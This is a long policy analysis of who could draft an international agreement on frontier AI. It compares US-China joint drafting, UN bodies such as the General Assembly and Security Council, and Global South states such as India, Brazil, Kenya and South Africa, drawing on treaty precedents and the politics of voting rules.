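The American and Chinese texts are so close that officials must have worked from common wording, which shows that the two governments can do a modest kind of joint drafting. The differences are small but would cause trouble in a treaty. The White House said the leaders had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's text does not use it. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. An "SI incident" could therefore mean a failure of any AI system or only of a kind that may not exist yet, and a government that wanted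 to avoid reporting an incident could choose the second meaning.

The dates matter less. An October meeting would have satisfied the American wording and not the Chinese, but a December meeting would satisfy neither.

Neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline, lists what a warning must contain or covers what happens if one side stays silent. These are the parts of an agreement that take technical work. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written as the summit ended, reported that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. The announcements that followed did not change that. Neither government has to ratify anything, and either could stop responding at any time without breaking a treaty.

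The summit also produced a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The story quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw these working-level arrangements as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders. The AI channel still depends on them. Treasury Secretary Bessent has led the American side, and the talks grew out of tariff negotiations. At the summit the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. If the truce failed, the same officials would be handling both AI and the trade dispute.

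### What happened in November

*玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, carried by Wallstreetcn, describes plans for the next session. The article is by Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account that often reports on relations with the United States. It quotes people close to the Chinese negotiators, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November. They would begin with how to classify risks, including what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should follow if a government failed to report. Finally, they would discuss how to include more countries' views.

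This is quite a good outline for an incident agreement. It puts definitions before duties and includes the awkward question of non-compliance, though it is only one side's account of the agenda.

Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reported on 11 November that Bessent said the US government had begun work on a new round of dialogue and that the two countries were building the direct channel. EconoTimes still described the talks as due on 17 November, as did the caption to Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) a week later. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the session had taken place, or to have published a definition, a list of contacts or a procedure. Officials may have met quietly, but that would give other governments nothing to build on.

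Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than Biden and Xi went in November 2024, when they affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

In a single interview, Bessent applied the principle to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and then to the launch of a "major military operation". The first version would cover a drone's choice of target, while the last might cover only the order to start a campaign. Under the last version, a person could approve that order and then let software choose thousands of targets. Two leaders can agree on a principle in a conversation, but somebody has to decide what it covers before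 either military can follow it.

The same trip also showed strain in the relationship. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described the presidents holding hands and briefly hugging, but no settlement on chips. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) questioned how much pressure the détente could withstand, given the chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and the change of power in Congress. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

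### A joint draft

The United States has drafted a treaty with its main rival before. On 24 August 1967, the American and Soviet governments submitted separate but identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aimed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, to an eighteen-country disarmament committee in Geneva. They could do so partly because they co-chaired the committee, the General Assembly had agreed on principles for the treaty in 1965, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had inspectors. The United States had also given up a plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, which the Soviet Union feared would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. The two governments still disagreed about inspections, so they left that article blank until the following January. Most importantly, the treaty mainly restrained other countries, since both governments kept their own weapons.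 The United States and China have few of these advantages. They both fear attacks by AI systems that nobody controls, and they too could leave a disputed article blank at first. But they chair no negotiation together, no body has given them principles or a mandate, no inspectorate for AI exists, and their dispute over chips is getting worse. Limits on frontier AI would also fall first on their own companies. A treaty to keep dangerous models away from other countries and armed groups would be more like the 1967 agreement, though China's support for open models would be an obstacle.

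Wang Yi has nonetheless proposed something close to joint drafting. On 23 October he told two American visitors that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Wang made the remark at the Xiong'an forum, whose participants later called for equal participation by all countries under the UN. The two positions are compatible only if other countries can change what the two powers propose, since countries presented with finished rules would not be participating equally.

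The main objection to a text drafted by two powers is that other countries would suffer from incidents, pay for compliance and depend on the models it covers, without having had a say in the rules. The United States and China might also agree too easily on some points. Both have developers to protect, so both might prefer a high threshold for reporting and a narrow right for outsiders to inspect. Each would check the other's draft for national advantage, but neither would have much reason to object to an advantage they shared. On Buchanan and Keohane's account, such a text would lack both a fair procedure and accountability to the people it affects.

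Defenders of joint drafting can reply that the United States and China would carry most of the burden, and that a treaty acceptable to everyone except the two main AI powers would protect nobody. They can also point out that a first draft need not be final. Other states changed the 1967 US-Soviet draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before it opened for signature, and won a commitment by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament talks. About 190 states eventually joined. India, which sat on the Geneva committee that negotiated the treaty, called it discriminatory and has never signed it. Critics have complained ever since about the nuclear powers' slow progress on disarmament.

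The reply is convincing for some texts and weak for others, depending on who would owe the duties. If the United States and China agree to warn each other within 72 hours when a model escapes control, they bind only themselves, and other countries lose nothing they now have. The two could reasonably write that text alone and invite others to join later. If they decide which countries may buy advanced chips or train large models, they bind countries that had no part in the drafting. Those countries need real power to amend the draft before it is final, and a promise to consult them afterwards would not be enough.

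As joint drafters, the United States and China would have a clear advantage in access, because they control the developers whose records matter. They would also have strong technical capacity if they brought in people who test models and did not leave the work to trade officials. A joint draft could survive the mistrust between them, since neither would have to accept the other's wording unseen. But they could not be neutral towards other countries, and for now they do not want the same document.

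The most promising subjects are therefore those that require neither side to reveal much. Abiri suggested in Caixin that the next topic should be what developers must do before releasing a system. The two governments could agree on a list of tests and each enforce it under its own law, without inspecting the other's laboratories or sharing details of a model's weaknesses. They could also settle what counts as an incident by working through cases already public. Both exercises would produce wording that other countries could test and amend, and would give the two governments practice at drafting longer texts together.

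## United Nations bodies as drafting forums

The United Nations has 193 members and includes almost every country, whereas an AI agreement written by the United States and China alone would leave out most of the countries it affected. At the Bridgetown summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, António Guterres argued that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because no other body represents the whole world, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). His argument rests on universality, the principle that every state may take part on formally equal terms.

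### What universality adds and what it costs

Governments are more likely to accept rules they had a say in, and most have had little say on AI. The G7 and the OECD admit only a minority of states. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July had never taken part in any discussion of AI. If a smaller forum drafted the rules, many of those governments would not see them until the text was finished.

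A wide membership also makes bargains possible. States without frontier developers gain little directly from limits on frontier models, but they might accept duties of their own in return for help with AI technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty relied partly on such a bargain, promising peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

But including every country makes agreement harder. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) calls this the central tension of any universal process. Suppose all 193 members had to agree on the 72-hour reporting clause. One would want an exemption for national security, another would want money for investigators, and a third would object to the deadline. A chair who needs everyone's agreement can satisfy them most easily by making the reporting duty vaguer. A government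 that wants no treaty can dispute the wording until time runs out.

Countries with equal votes can also have unequal influence. A delegation of two people, for example, cannot follow four working groups at once. EconoTimes reported that Zambia abstained in November on a resolution about AI governance because poorer countries had no secure funding to take a meaningful part in next year's Global Dialogue.

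How much a broad membership weakens a text depends largely on the voting rule. The UN's political bodies differ in both their voting rules and their powers.

| Body | What it can do about an AI agreement | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Open treaty talks, set their rules and adopt the result | A majority of those voting, or two thirds on "important questions" |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Discuss, and publish a summary | Co-chairs willing to write the summary |
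| Security Council | Impose duties on every UN member | Nine of 15 votes and no veto |
| Secretary-General | Propose, convene and mediate | Member states willing to act on the proposal |

### The General Assembly

General Assembly resolutions on AI are recommendations that states can ignore, but the Assembly can also set up a negotiating committee. This normally takes only a simple majority, not counting abstentions. Türkiye, for example, has called for a UN convention on AI. It could get talks started by proposing a resolution that named a forum, a scope and a deadline, then winning the vote.

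Opponents could try to require a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly. The UN Charter requires one for "important questions", which include recommendations on international peace and security, and the Assembly can add other questions to the list by a simple majority. In December 2018 it voted by 75 to 72 to require two thirds for a US draft resolution condemning Hamas. The draft then won a clear majority, with 87 votes in favour, but failed because it fell short of two thirds. Presenting frontier AI as a threat to international security strengthens the case for a treaty but also gives opponents an argument for the higher threshold.

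In November, the Assembly's Second Committee passed a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. A two-thirds majority would have required 91 votes. The co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to Kommersant. The 13-paragraph draft excluded military uses of AI and called for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life.

The EU's members voted against the draft, although nothing in that outline seems likely to alarm a European government. Ireland, speaking for them, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks on substance had taken place. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy UN ambassador,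 dismissed such reasons as a cover for delay and said the supporters wanted to build their digital future without a few countries and corporations dictating to them.

The draft probably lost some votes because of its sponsor. Global Issues reported that more than 120 states had backed the American-led AI resolution of March 2024. But the American attitude to the UN has also changed since then, and recorded votes have become routine. The committee voted on 12 of the 13 texts it approved that day. A resolution on sand and dust storms passed by 179 to three, with the United States objecting to its mention of meetings in Tehran. Even so, the 57 votes against the AI text stand out.

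Those votes do not show how states would divide over a treaty. Mexico voted for the Russian draft but asked states to respect the mandates of the existing scientific panel and Global Dialogue, so it might oppose a process that competed with them. Norway and Switzerland voted against the draft but might support a treaty with a different sponsor. A state that wanted to open talks would do better to start with governments like Norway's and Switzerland's than to count on the 79.

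The Assembly can also act over the objections of great powers. In late 2025 it adopted a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to five, with Russia and the United States both against, according to the United Nations. The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier. This time it said the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution only convened informal exchanges in Geneva. Its sponsors had a large enough majority to open treaty talks, but presumably didn't because talks without the main military powers would have achieved little.

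A UN mandate cannot keep a reluctant state in negotiations. Nigeria's 2024 resolution opened the UN tax talks, but the United States walked out of them at the first session in February 2025.

### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Assembly created the Global Dialogue by consensus, and the Dialogue's first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The session drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. The Dialogue is the first forum with an Assembly mandate in which all governments can discuss AI governance alongside companies, researchers and civil society.

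The format suits speeches better than drafting. If each of 170 states had spoken for five minutes, the speeches would have lasted 14 hours, most of a two-day meeting. The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. States did not negotiate the summary, so they can disown any sentence in it. A future drafter could still use it to find points on which governments already agree.

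López and Tammsaar highlighted protecting children from AI-related harms as one recurring theme. EJIL: Talk! found that access to AI technology, and countries' ability to set conditions on it, was another common theme, and judged that it could produce commitments. Participants disagreed about human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention rights, dignity or freedom in its statement. Neither did Japan or Türkiye, so negotiators of a convention along Turkish lines might disagree over its preamble from the start. Participants also said little about which forum should prevent AI from endangering peace and security.

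A treaty that grew out of the Dialogue would therefore probably have a strong chapter on access and a thin one on frontier risk. It could still be useful, because the access chapter would appeal to the countries a drafter would need to win over, and a more specialised body could write the frontier chapter. But the two chapters would need to depend on each other, or states would accept the help with access and postpone the limits on frontier AI.

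The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priorities. That is more than a summary but much less than a negotiating mandate. The location could cause trouble because the United States issues the visas. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that the United States kept Palestinian President Mahmoud Abbas away from the Assembly in September for the second year running. A universal forum loses some of its standing if the host can exclude a participant.

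### The Security Council

If the Security Council finds a threat to international peace, it can bind all UN members, including those that never agreed to the rule it imposes. It has occasionally used this power to write something close to general legislation. Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council adopted it seven months after President George W. Bush asked for it, far faster than states usually negotiate a treaty.

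A similar resolution on AI could require every state to keep dangerous models away from armed groups and to investigate attacks by AI agents on its territory. The five permanent members, who include the United States and China, might accept this because most of the new work would fall on other states. But any of the five could veto a limit on its own developers. The Council can therefore make rules quickly for other states, but not for its permanent members. India objected to this kind of rulemaking in 2004, complaining that the Council was legislating for states that had not consented, and a resolution on AI would revive the complaint.

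France could easily call the Security Council's September meeting on frontier AI because no member can veto a procedural decision. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes the knowledge needed for cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain, which would put AI within the Council's remit. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write common rules within the UN and build a global governance mechanism.

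The Council heard evidence that day and had no draft to consider. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that executives from three AI companies also spoke, and some of them wanted common standards too.

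*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* called uncontrolled AI an unprecedented threat that none of the Council's members would choose. If Bengio is right, the permanent members have a shared interest that a resolution could serve, but their speeches showed that they are far from acting on it. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. According to Xinhua, Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls and said that international dialogue must rest on consensus. Two months later Russia put its own AI resolution to a vote and won against the opposition of 57 states, which suggests that governments choose between consensus and a majority vote according to whether they expect to win.

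### The Secretary-General and the Bridgetown call

The UN Charter lets the Secretary-General bring any threat to peace to the Security Council's attention. It does not empower the Secretary-General to open treaty talks, so whoever holds the office has to propose and persuade. At the Bridgetown summit, which the UN and Barbados co-hosted, Guterres called for a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

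The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, and it would help countries put these into practice. The list is a sensible outline, but Guterres did not say whether the framework should be a treaty, and its name resembles that of a voluntary guide that the US standards institute published in 2023. This ambiguity makes the proposal easier to welcome, but a drafter would have to resolve it before writing the first article, because a treaty and a voluntary guide would have to be worded differently throughout.

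Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the developer's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of sale. A drafter could turn both ideas into clauses fairly quickly, and small states could insist on a kill switch in their own contracts without waiting for a treaty.

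The one-year deadline is probably too short for anything binding. World leaders called for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in September 2024, and the Assembly took eleven months just to agree on how to set them up. Guterres had also wanted negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin by the end of 2026. ABC News reported two days before the Bridgetown summit that this effort had failed.

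Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so almost all of the year he allowed falls within his successor's term. The new Secretary-General can drop the call, repeat it or assign a team of lawyers to it. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, and each permanent member can veto a candidate. This procedure favours people whom both Washington and Beijing can tolerate. Such a person is useful for access to both governments but may be slow to press either.

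The office has sometimes produced texts that enemies would sign. In July 2022, while at war, Russia and Ukraine signed identical copies of a grain export agreement that Guterres had proposed and Türkiye had helped to broker. It let ships leave Ukrainian ports for a year, until Russia withdrew. But both governments wanted to export food, and the agreement dealt with only a few ports and one shipping corridor. The Secretary-General's good offices might also suit a narrow text on warning other countries about escaped AI agents, but they would not suit a comprehensive framework.

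### Two negotiations under different voting rules

The voting rule can affect whether talks produce a treaty. The cybercrime talks and the autonomous weapons talks both dealt with digital technology and faced opposition from major powers, but only the cybercrime talks have led to a treaty.

A simple majority was enough to open the cybercrime talks, but in 2021 Brazil persuaded the Assembly to require two thirds for decisions on substance if consensus failed. The 79 states that had backed Russia's mandate fell well short of two thirds and could not impose a text. The 60 that had opposed it could not count on blocking one, so both sides had a reason to bargain. The Assembly adopted the convention in 2024 without a vote. The United Kingdom and many EU members, which had voted against opening the talks, signed it in Hanoi the following year. The United States did not sign at the ceremony, and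 human rights groups still object to the surveillance powers in the convention.

The autonomous weapons talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons, and each of the 128 countries that have ratified it has a veto. Before the November meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations. According to campaigners, most countries supported work towards a treaty, but Russia and the United States blocked stronger language. The seven countries had to settle for two more years of talks.

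The consensus rule kept states from reaching treaty talks, even though they had ideas for what a treaty should contain. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI describes growing support for a two-part structure, which would ban weapons that soldiers cannot use within the laws of war and restrict the rest. States still disagree about which weapons belong in each part, but negotiators usually settle such questions during treaty talks.

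The two cases also differ in what states stood to gain, not only in the voting rule. Police in every country want evidence from abroad, so even opponents of the cybercrime mandate had something to gain from a convention. Armed forces that expect an advantage from autonomous weapons have much less to gain from a ban, and would probably have resisted one under any voting rule. The Assembly's majority could move the subject out of the consensus forum at any time, but it could not make the United States or Russia accept the outcome.

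The General Assembly voted in December 2016 to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and 122 states adopted it the following July. No country with nuclear weapons took part or has joined since. Frontier AI falls somewhere between nuclear weapons and cybercrime. American developers, unlike nuclear forces, need foreign customers, so a treaty among 120 countries could affect them if its members required compliance for access to their markets. But the treaty could not give inspectors access to the developers' laboratories or a way to establish what happened during training.

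The two rules can also be combined. Governments negotiated the nuclear test ban by consensus in Geneva, where India blocked the final text in August 1996. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within weeks by 158 votes to three, with the United States and China in favour. Consensus let the major powers negotiate without the risk of being outvoted on a clause, and the Assembly vote prevented a single objector from blocking adoption. The method depends on the major powers wanting a treaty, and India's refusal to join has helped to keep this one from entering into force.

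### Who would write a UN text

If the UN voted to open talks, it would still need to decide who drafts the text. The Global Dialogue is too large to do it, and the Security Council is too narrow. The most likely arrangement is a committee of the General Assembly whose chair writes the text, as in the cybercrime talks.

Such a committee would have a better claim to legitimacy than any other drafter, provided the vote that created it was not too close. Its neutrality would depend on its staff and chair. The Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments, but that rule does not cover the committee's chair, who would need to come from a country that both Washington and Beijing trust. The committee's clearest weakness would be technical capacity, because the UN trains no frontier models and has no laboratory to test them. The scientific panel can explain the evidence to negotiators,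 but the negotiators would need engineers to turn it into thresholds.

Access is uneven, because China favours the UN as a forum and the current US administration does not. Developers' chief executives were willing to brief the Security Council, which is encouraging, but giving a briefing is much easier than handing over incident records. A UN committee could start without American consent by collecting governments' proposals, testing definitions on public incidents and publishing a draft by the 2028 US presidential election.

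The resolution that creates the committee should be drafted as carefully as the treaty. A sponsor that has no frontier developers and no quarrel with the West would attract states that rejected the Russian draft. The resolution should set the two-thirds rule from the start, to avoid a dispute two years later, and should leave military AI to the Geneva talks. It should also require the committee to meet in Geneva, so that no great power controls delegates' visas.

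## India and other Global South states as lead drafters

India, Brazil, Kenya and South Africa could each sponsor a resolution to open treaty talks on AI. None of them has a frontier developer, and India and Kenya are on fairly good terms with the West. Each can also claim to represent the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, most of which took no part in earlier AI agreements. The strength of that claim depends on which countries were absent from those agreements and whether they have asked anyone to speak for them.

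### The 118 missing states

The best-known evidence comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN's expert High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 had endorsed none of the seven non-UN AI initiatives that the body selected.

The seven initiatives were the OECD AI principles, the G20 AI principles, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's convention, a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the Bletchley and Seoul summit declarations. Membership of the EU or the African Union did not count as taking part. Only the G7 countries took part in all seven, and no other country could have, because one was the G7's own statement.

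The advisory body left regional schemes and UN texts out of its count, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which almost every country had accepted. The 118 countries were therefore absent from forums with restricted membership or invitation lists, but not from all AI rule-making. But governments can endorse a text without helping to write it, so probably more than 118 had no part in the drafting.

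Participation has widened since 2024, most visibly at India's AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The table sorts countries by UN regional group and compares the advisory body's count with the list of endorsers that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the summit's declaration.

| Regional group | Members | In at least one of the seven initiatives | Endorsed the New Delhi declaration |
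|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 6 | 12 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 | 24 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 33 | 8 | 13 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 22 | 16 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 29 | 25 |
| Total | 193 | 75 | 90 |

In New Delhi, 49 members of the first three groups endorsed the declaration, twice as many as in all seven earlier initiatives together, but 92 of the groups' 141 members did not. Every state can now attend the UN's Global Dialogue, so the figure of 118 no longer measures who may join the discussion, though it is still a fair guide to who has not helped write a text.

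### Who may speak for them

None of the four candidates is among the 118 missing countries. India, Brazil and South Africa belong to the G20, and Kenya endorsed the Bletchley declaration. Like the missing countries, the four depend on foreign models, but that similarity does not give them authority to speak for the 118. When Nigeria introduced the tax resolution in 2024, it spoke for the African states, which could have chosen another speaker. No group has asked India to draft an AI treaty. If India wrote a clause that harmed Zambia, Zambia could vote against the text but could not replace the drafter. On Buchanan and Keohane's account, India would not be accountable to the people it claimed to represent.

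The missing countries also disagree about what they want. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from September's debates. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, refused to surrender his country's technological future to "paranoia". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate pre-emptively, while the Turkish president asked for a convention. In November, Paraguay voted against the Russian resolution and Mexico did not, EconoTimes reported. A drafter therefore could not credibly claim to know the Global South's view on limiting frontier models.

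Developing countries agree more about procedure. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had not adequately helped create, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story in Dunya News. Mia Mottley of Barbados and Cuba's delegate made much the same demand.

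A sponsor could meet this demand by getting a mandate from a group before drafting anything. The Group of 77 is the largest candidate, but it issues statements jointly with China, which would make the US government suspicious. The African Group has 54 votes and no frontier developer. If its members agreed on a short list of aims, named a state to pursue them and kept the right to see each draft, that state would have a better claim to speak for others than India has now.

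### The New Delhi summit

India's summit was the first in the Bletchley series held in the Global South. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the summit's declaration by the close. The ministry's list has since grown to 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. It includes the United States and the United Kingdom, which had both declined to sign in Paris a year earlier. China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel also endorsed the declaration. South Africa, Nigeria and Pakistan are not on the list.

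India won these endorsements with a text that requires very little of its signatories. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The signatories "take note of" most of the text's schemes, including a charter on spreading access to AI and a network of scientific institutions. In diplomatic usage, to "take note of" something is to acknowledge it without approving it.

The New Delhi Declaration barely touches on severe risks. In the paragraph on security, the signatories say it "remains important" to understand the "potential security aspects" better, and they recognise industry-led voluntary measures. They do not mention loss of control, cyberattacks, biological weapons or incident reporting. India had accepted stronger language in 2023, when it endorsed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life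 Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said people discussed these dangers in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but the official outcome left them out (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

The declaration's text barely changed at the summit. On 10 February, nine days before the declaration's date, EU officials circulated a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The final version mainly corrects its spelling and grammar. Some governments had presumably commented on earlier drafts, but a country that first saw the text in New Delhi could only accept or decline it.

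In two further voluntary commitments, leading developers agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. The testing matters for safety because a safeguard that works in English can fail in another language. A drafter could turn the testing commitment into a treaty clause by listing the languages and requiring developers to publish the results.

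### India as a drafter

India showed at the New Delhi summit that it can get Washington and Beijing to agree to the same text, but it has not shown that it can do so with commitments either government would find burdensome. Michael Kratsios again rejected centralised oversight at the summit and encouraged countries to build on American technology. India also has some commercial leverage over developers, since Anthropic calls it its second-largest market.

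India's technical capacity is growing, but mostly in areas that would do little to help it draft an AI agreement. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics minister, expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. The largest pledges cover longer periods. Reliance, an Indian conglomerate, promised $110 billion over seven years, and its rival Adani promised $100 billion by 2035. The money is for data centres and their power supply, and India could run other countries' models in those centres without learning how the models fail. The AI safety institute that India announced in January 2025, built around the country's universities, is more useful for drafting. India would still need to show that the institute can test frontier models before other governments relied on India's definitions.

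India's neutrality depends on which clause it is drafting. During the summit it joined Pax Silica, an American-led chip supply alliance that aims to counter China's AI efforts. China would therefore distrust an Indian draft on computing power or export controls, though it might accept an Indian list of incident categories. Pakistan would be harder to satisfy. It fought a brief conflict with India in May 2025 and is a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026).

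India does not appear to have said officially whether it wants a binding treaty on frontier AI, but its statements and votes suggest it does not. *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’* (George, 2025) cited Prime Minister Narendra Modi's call for governance and standards that address risks and promote innovation. A year later the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models. In December 2023 India was one of only four states to vote against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and it has called a binding instrument on them premature. Its rejection of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that it would probably also refuse any treaty that gave existing AI powers privileges denied to latecomers.

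India would therefore make a good host and a plausible co-sponsor, particularly for a text on access to AI. It is a weaker choice to draft binding limits on frontier models, because it has not yet shown that it wants them. It could change that impression with little effort, for instance by circulating an incident-reporting clause that also covered Indian data centres.

### Brazil, Kenya and South Africa

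Brazil has the strongest record in rule-making. It proposed the two-thirds voting rule that helped the cybercrime talks succeed, and it was one of the seven states that asked in November for negotiations on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 its Senate passed an AI bill with binding duties and penalties, so its officials have worked on the kind of wording a treaty needs. Brazil also chaired the July 2025 summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, whose leaders called for AI governance centred on the UN. American officials may count its role in BRICS against it, since China and Russia are members. Relations with Washington suffered that year when the United States put 50% tariffs on many Brazilian goods.

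Kenya is better placed between the United States, which named it a major non-NATO ally in 2024, and China, its largest bilateral lender. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration and was the only African founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes. Nairobi also hosts the UN's only headquarters in the Global South, which would help African delegations with small travel budgets. But Kenya has few people who have tested frontier models and would have to rely on others for most of its technical expertise.

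South Africa has asked most directly for a part in writing the rules. Its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, told the General Assembly in September that Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules" on AI, and linked this to the continent's critical minerals. South Africa also has a useful precedent from 1995, when, having dismantled its own nuclear weapons, it proposed the principles and stronger treaty reviews that helped persuade other states to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. However, poor relations with the United States limit its access. The United States boycotted the G20 summit that South Africa hosted in 2025, and President Trump said afterwards that South Africa would not be invited to the next one.

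Kenya and South Africa have endorsed Finland and Norway's call for control of frontier models, including testing before release and independent evaluation. Their position on severe risk is clearer than India's. With a technical partner and a mandate from the African Group, Kenya would probably be the most acceptable sponsor of the four. Brazil would be the better lead drafter if the United States agreed to work from Brazil's text.

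### Access in return for safety

Whichever of these states drafted the agreement, other developing countries would ask for computing power and skills alongside any safety rules. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked the General Assembly for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Xinhua reported that participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. The demand also has official standing, because the General Assembly set up its scientific panel and Global Dialogue partly to bridge digital divides, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

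Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, connected this demand to limits on frontier AI. He told the Security Council in September that Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI development seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He warned that a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held the others back. Dar still supported safety rules. He wanted humans to limit how fast AI systems gain capabilities, and asked for measures to prevent accidents and escalation.

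A drafter can check a clause for gatekeeping by asking whom it would stop. A limit on the computing power used in any new training run would stop OpenAI first, since Pakistani companies are nowhere near it. A licensing scheme that exempted existing models would protect OpenAI and stop newcomers. A draft could present either as a safety measure, but only the licensing scheme would be the kind of gatekeeping Dar fears.

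The objection to adding development goals is that they could prevent agreement on the treaty. Negotiators would have to settle who pays, how much and to whom. This can take a long time. In climate talks, rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year by 2020 and reached that sum two years late. A government that disliked the safety rules could use a dispute about money as a pretext for opposing them. The goals can also conflict with safety, because more computing power in more countries means more sites to inspect. Since few countries can train frontier models, a treaty could cover most of the danger without satisfying the other 180 or so.

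Supporters reply that most states will not join without something in return, and that their absence will matter more over time. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence noted that the cost of building advanced systems is rising, while the cost of any given system falls. A capability that three companies have today could therefore be within reach of dozens of countries in a few years. If a treaty had left those countries out, its members would then need their cooperation but have nothing to offer them.

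The Montreal Protocol on ozone suggests how to reconcile the two positions. China and India stayed out until its members agreed in 1990 to create a fund for developing countries, and both then joined. The fund paid the extra cost of giving up ozone-destroying chemicals, which engineers could estimate factory by factory, rather than paying for development in general. Members also acknowledged in the amended text that developing countries' capacity to comply would depend on that money and on technology transfer, so donors weakened the treaty when they paid late.

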